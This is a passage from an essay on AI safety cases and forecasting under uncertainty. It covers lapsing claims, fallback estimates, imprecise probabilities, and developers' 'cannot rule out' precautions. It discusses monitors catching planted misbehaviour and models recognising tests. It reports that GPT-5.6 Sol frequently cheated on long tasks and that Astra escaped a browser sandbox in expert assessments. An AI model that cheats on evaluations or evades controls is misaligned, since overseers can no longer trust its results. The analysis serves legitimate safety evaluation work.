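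A well-written case divides its conclusion into separate claims and gives the evidence for each. As in the earlier lists of assumptions, each claim also has an observable sign that its evidence no longer applies. When the sign appears, the claim lapses, along with every conclusion that relies on it. The thresholds in this example are invented:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
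| Fewer than 0.3% of conversations contain a serious failure | 1,000 randomly chosen conversations without one | The model or its tools change, or the share of long conversations doubles |
| Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | The model labels tests and real conversations as tests at similar rates | It labels tests as tests more than three times as often |
| Monitors catch most misbehaviour | They found 95 of 100 planted cases | They find fewer than 90 in a monthly repeat |
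| The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe | Capability tests well below a stated threshold | A score approaches the threshold, or the tests can no longer measure the system |

A lapsed claim isn't proof of danger. The system may still be safe, but the old argument no longer shows it.

A case also needs an expiry date, because conditions can change without any single event that would trigger a review. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's release than between releases, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A 0.3% bound from March is weak evidence about the rate in October, even if the developer hasn't retrained the model.

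Safety claims can depend on one another in ways that aren't obvious while they all hold. A monitor that misses 5% of misbehaviour may be acceptable as long as the claim that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe holds. Once that capability claim lapses, the missed 5% matters much more, and the developer may have no evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour that are now dangerous. A careful safety case therefore lists in advance which other claims must be re-examined, and sets the capability threshold low enough to leave time to do so.

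Suppose a developer plans to let a chat model send emails. The 0.3% claim no longer applies because the model could not send email in any of the 1,000 tested conversations. The monitoring claim no longer applies either, unless the planted cases included outgoing messages. The developer also needs to repeat the capability tests with the email tool. It can keep offering the model without email under the existing safety case while it runs the new tests.

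## What to report and do when the method abstains

The main objection to abstaining is that someone has to decide whether to release an AI model even if no method can predict what it will do. Releasing it makes sense only if the chance of serious harm is low enough, and holding it back makes sense only if the chance is high enough, so either choice relies on an estimate of that chance. On this view, a forecaster who declines to state a probability only hides the estimate from people who might have criticised it.

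Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) defends such probabilities on the grounds that a number is the clearest way to state even a lightly held opinion. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing by 2050, but the word "unlikely" covers both. Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't measure how much someone knows. For example, the right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should therefore say 50%. People find that figure absurd because they know quite a lot, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world.

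Most of this is right about people, but not about the methods they use. Alexander notes that several models may apply to a problem and that people need informal reasoning to decide how far to trust each one. Knowing that a method does not apply helps with that reasoning. If the method returns a number anyway, the forecaster may give it weight it doesn't deserve. A forecaster whose method has abstained can still say "20%", as long as readers know the figure came from somewhere else.

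A decision also reveals less about probabilities than the objection suggests. Suppose extra safeguards for a new model cost $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the model has some dangerous ability. If $p$ is the chance that it does, the safeguards are worth buying when

$$100p > 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 2\%$$

A developer who buys them is acting as if $p$ is above 2%, which could mean 3% or 90%. So the developer doesn't need a precise value for $p$, only good reason to think it is above or below 2%.

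The two coins also differ once more evidence can arrive. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin, but about 92% for a coin that could equally well have had any bias. Anyone who could wait for more evidence before deciding needs to know which kind of 50% they have. Alexander replies that they can ask, but readers of a published forecast usually can't, so the forecaster should say which kind it is.

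The objection is still right that the decision-maker can't abstain. If forecasters withhold a number and offer nothing else, the decision-maker will probably use an old forecast or act as if the risk were zero. A forecaster who abstains should therefore supply a fallback forecast, or at least say whether the probability is likely above or below the threshold.

### Choosing a fallback

Suppose the new model solved every task in the developer's hacking test, so the test can't show how much further its abilities go. The developer could fall back on any of these:

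| Fallback | Possible report | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | One of our last ten models had such an ability | The new model is typical of the ten |
| Bound | It can do at least what the hardest task requires | It passed without cheating or memorised answers |
| Scenarios | Plans for a model slightly beyond the test and for one far beyond it | The list includes the outcome that matters |
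| Range of probabilities | Between 1% and 20% | Nothing the developer knows justifies a figure outside the range |
| Expert judgement | Eight specialists gave a median of 15% | The specialists have relevant evidence and don't share a bias |

A base rate depends on which past cases the developer counts. If the developer counts only the three earlier models that also solved every task in the tests of their day, the base rate might be one in three instead of one in ten. Both figures are well above 2%, so the developer should buy the safeguards either way. The choice of class matters far more for events unlike anything in the record. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly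 accidents, but none of these is much evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

Scenarios avoid this problem because they don't need probabilities. They are most useful when one plan does reasonably well in all of them. If one plan is best for a slightly stronger model and another for a much stronger one, the developer still has to judge how likely each scenario is.

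A range of probabilities is a middle option between scenarios and a single estimate. The standard way to update a range, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes, is to update each probability in it separately. Suppose the developer starts with a range of 1% to 20%, then gets a test result that is five times as likely if the model has the dangerous ability. The range becomes 4.8% to 56%. The old range didn't settle the decision because it included the 2% threshold, but the new range is entirely above that threshold. The starting range can't be too wide, however. If it includes everything between 0 and 100%, no result short of proof will change it.

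Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can hold a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Isaac Levi thought that a single number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence. Elga (2010) quotes this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* and argues against it, challenging anyone who uses ranges to explain how they guide action. Suppose one bet wins $30 if an event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, and a second bet has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees a profit of $10. But if someone's range for the event is 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. A person who refuses every such bet will turn down both and miss the guaranteed $10.

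Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A developer can meet much of the practical challenge by publishing a decision rule with the range, such as "we will add the safeguards if any part of the range is above 2%". This cautious rule would sometimes waste money, but outsiders can see what it requires.

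Expert judgement is the easiest fallback to obtain, but it is also one of the hardest to check. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Few participants changed their minds. The experts' median estimate was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

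Past scores can't show which group to trust on such small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably from Brier scores that the other is better. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these extinction estimates, although they support forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record. The argument is persuasive against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. It is weaker when a measure would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1%, because both medians are above that. Even then, both groups could share an upward bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

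### When the argument may be wrong

A claim that a risk is below some tiny figure needs particular care, because the argument for the figure is often much less certain than the figure suggests. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_s$ the risk if it is sound and $r_f$ the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is then

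$$r = (1-f)\,r_s + f\,r_f$$

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion. It has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in ten thousand. The total is

$$r \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-7}$$

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Ord and colleagues' own example is more pessimistic. They use one in a thousand for the risk if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million.

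Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a smaller probability from the same argument barely lowers the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference on catastrophic risks, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If we replace the one in a billion with a figure that small, the total is still about one in ten million.

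The chance of a serious flaw in the argument is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A key safety paper for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

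Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in that argument after the accelerator had run for five years. The argument relied on the fact that similar natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. But people could only observe a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found that the risk was tiny.

A second, independent argument reduces the problem much more than a smaller risk estimate does. Suppose another argument also puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a billion. If the arguments share assumptions, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first does, the total is about 11 in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis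 of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The first argument is that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, so black holes that form naturally would be detectable by their effects. If that argument fails too, the long lives of dense stars rule out black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly.

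This correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities. If a method gives a 30% chance of some AI milestone, but there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, in which case the milestone's chance would be 50%, the corrected probability is 32%. Doubt about an argument can also lower a probability, but it can hardly lower a stated risk of one in a billion.

Nobody can calculate the risk given a flaw with much confidence, as Ord and colleagues admit. The correction is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, and its main use is to stop people from relying on a figure like one in a billion. When a check reveals that an essential assumption is false, $f$ is 1 and the method's own figure drops out of the formula. The fallback forecast then has to estimate $r_f$, the probability given that the method doesn't apply.

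### Probability terms and confidence in the evidence

A forecaster who has chosen a fallback also has to decide how precisely to report it. Climate scientists have a formal system for this, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which uses two scales. *Confidence* is a qualitative rating, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. *Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

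The two scales are linked because authors should state the probability of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. With weaker evidence, they report something less precise. The last column of this table applies the scheme to AI forecasts, which Mastrandrea and colleagues didn't discuss.

| What the authors can determine | What they report | AI example |
|---|---|---|
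| Very little, because the process is poorly known | The evidence and level of agreement, without a confidence level | When AI will do month-long research projects unaided |
| The direction but not the size | Confidence in the direction, where possible | Whether AI will complete longer checkable software tasks |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, and the assumptions behind the estimate | The time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview |
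| A range | A probability for the range where possible, otherwise confidence | A doubling time of three to seven months |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood | Whether a model will fail in a conversation like those tested |
| A full distribution | Percentiles or a graph | The loss of a larger model within the tested jump in compute |

Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not", their term for a probability of 33–66%, to express a lack of knowledge. This prevents the confusion of saying "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know".

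If the scheme let authors mention only what they were confident about, readers would never hear of the outcomes that scientists understand least, which may also be the worst. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore ask authors to describe unlikely, high-impact outcomes in words when they can't give numbers, and they allow low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if the authors explain why. Alexander could fairly object that a reader can't put "low confidence" into a calculation. A forecaster can satisfy both sides by giving the graded statement and adding a personal probability, clearly labelled as a judgement.

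A forecaster can also limit a claim without a formal scale. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. AISI adds that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Because it tested only hacking, it makes no claim about the gap in areas such as biology, not even one with low confidence.

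AISI also calls its result "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The result therefore doesn't support adding 4 to 7 months and expecting open-weight models to match them between August and November. AISI still advises companies to prepare quickly, which is reasonable, because a short gap can be a sensible assumption for planning defences even if it isn't a reliable forecast.

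AISI grades some of its evidence informally. It treats results from its simulated company networks as weaker than those from its short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI's plain sentences are easier to apply to a single result than the IPCC's fixed terms, but fixed terms make it easier to compare findings across chapters.

### Writing a notice of non-applicability

Readers can't do much with a bare "does not apply". A useful notice identifies the assumption that failed or hasn't been tested, and includes the evidence for this. It also explains what readers can still conclude and what would make the method usable again. The two examples below are based on AISI's comparison and on METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The entries in the last row are suggestions, not commitments by either organisation.

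| Part of the notice | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap between open-weight and closed models outside hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A pass means that the model did the task as intended | The gap in hacking ability is the same as in other abilities |
| Evidence | Reviewers found frequent cheating, and the estimate ranges from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how they count it | All the tests measured hacking |
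| What readers can still conclude | The model is probably not far ahead of its rivals | Open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| What would restore the method | New long tasks with scorers that the model can't exploit | Similar tests of the same models in other fields |

The evidence should be specific enough for someone else to check. Mastrandrea and colleagues call this a traceable account, which includes the standards of evidence, the assumptions and how the authors combined different lines of evidence. They also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Teams writing abstention notices can use their remedy, in which each member, before discussing the case, writes down whether the method applies and what can still be said.

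The third part of the notice should indicate whether the old estimate is likely to be too high or too low, if anyone knows, because readers may otherwise keep using it.

The last part should state what evidence would end the abstention, so that it doesn't become permanent. "We will publish an estimate once we have results from 30 new tasks" is specific enough that readers can ask later whether the work has happened. "More research is needed" is too vague, because nobody could tell when enough research had been done.

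### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Two AI companies have specified what to do when tests give no clear result. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the requirement also covers a model it hasn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

This happened when Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model was clearly below that threshold. Opus 4 did better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but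 it put them in place because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It did rule out the need for the next level up. These two bounds were enough to choose safeguards without an estimate of the model's exact ability.

Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. It warned that determining this could take time, because the closer a model is to a threshold, the harder its status is to determine.

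OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety framework. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI immediately tightened security, restricted Astra's network access and tools, and monitored all agentic use of the model for risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

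The answer came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the score was hard to interpret because details of the flaws could have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI then placed it at the Critical level. The new test made the method usable again by replacing questions Astra might have seen, and the experts looked for abilities that no benchmark covered.

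### The costs of caution and of an all-clear

If OpenAI had treated its missing answer as an all-clear, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one. That supports its decision, but one confirmed suspicion doesn't show how often such suspicions are right. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $2 million per model and prevent a $100 million loss if the model has the dangerous ability. Preventing one such loss costs $20 million if one in ten models that trigger the precaution has the ability, but $200 million if only one in 100 does. The precaution breaks even at one in 50, or at one in 25 if the safeguards work only half the time. Developers should therefore record how each "cannot rule out" decision turns out, much as Chow's rule requires a realistic penalty for abstaining.

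These precautions place some burden on users and competitors as well as the developer. Anthropic accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate requests and would need extra computing power. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, and would initially cause more friction than the company ultimately intended. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. This restriction created some security risk too, because security staff outside the group couldn't use those abilities to find flaws in their own systems.

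Such burdens are a reason not to act on every conceivable danger. Dropping a pencil could conceivably cause a disaster, but Ord and colleagues argue that nothing suggests dropping it is more dangerous than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A developer similarly needs evidence that a danger is more than conceivable before acting on it, and both companies had some. Anthropic acted on test results clearly better than the previous model's, and OpenAI acted on strong preliminary scores and expert assessments.

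Treating a model as safe by default also weakens the developer's incentive to test it. A developer that tests slowly or not at all can carry on as before, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A cautious default gives the developer a reason to finish the tests, since a good result would allow it to lift the restrictions. This works only if the developer has said what result would be good enough and when it will review the evidence. Otherwise a temporary precaution can last for years without anyone learning whether it was necessary.

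Governments have a further reason for care, because the burden of their precautions falls on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of risk estimates it can't justify to them. They oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary, so a policy should also do good if the risk is high. This seems correct. The safeguards on Opus 4 come close to meeting both conditions, because the filters blocked only a narrow class of information, initially about biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions.

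The strength of the default should depend on how easily someone can reverse it. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If the developer delays publication for a month to finish the tests, users wait a month longer for access, but the developer can still publish afterwards. A missing forecast is a good reason for that delay if the tests so far give specific grounds for concern. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, which would greatly burden people who use open-weight models for privacy or research. A government that wants a permanent ban should have positive evidence of the danger.
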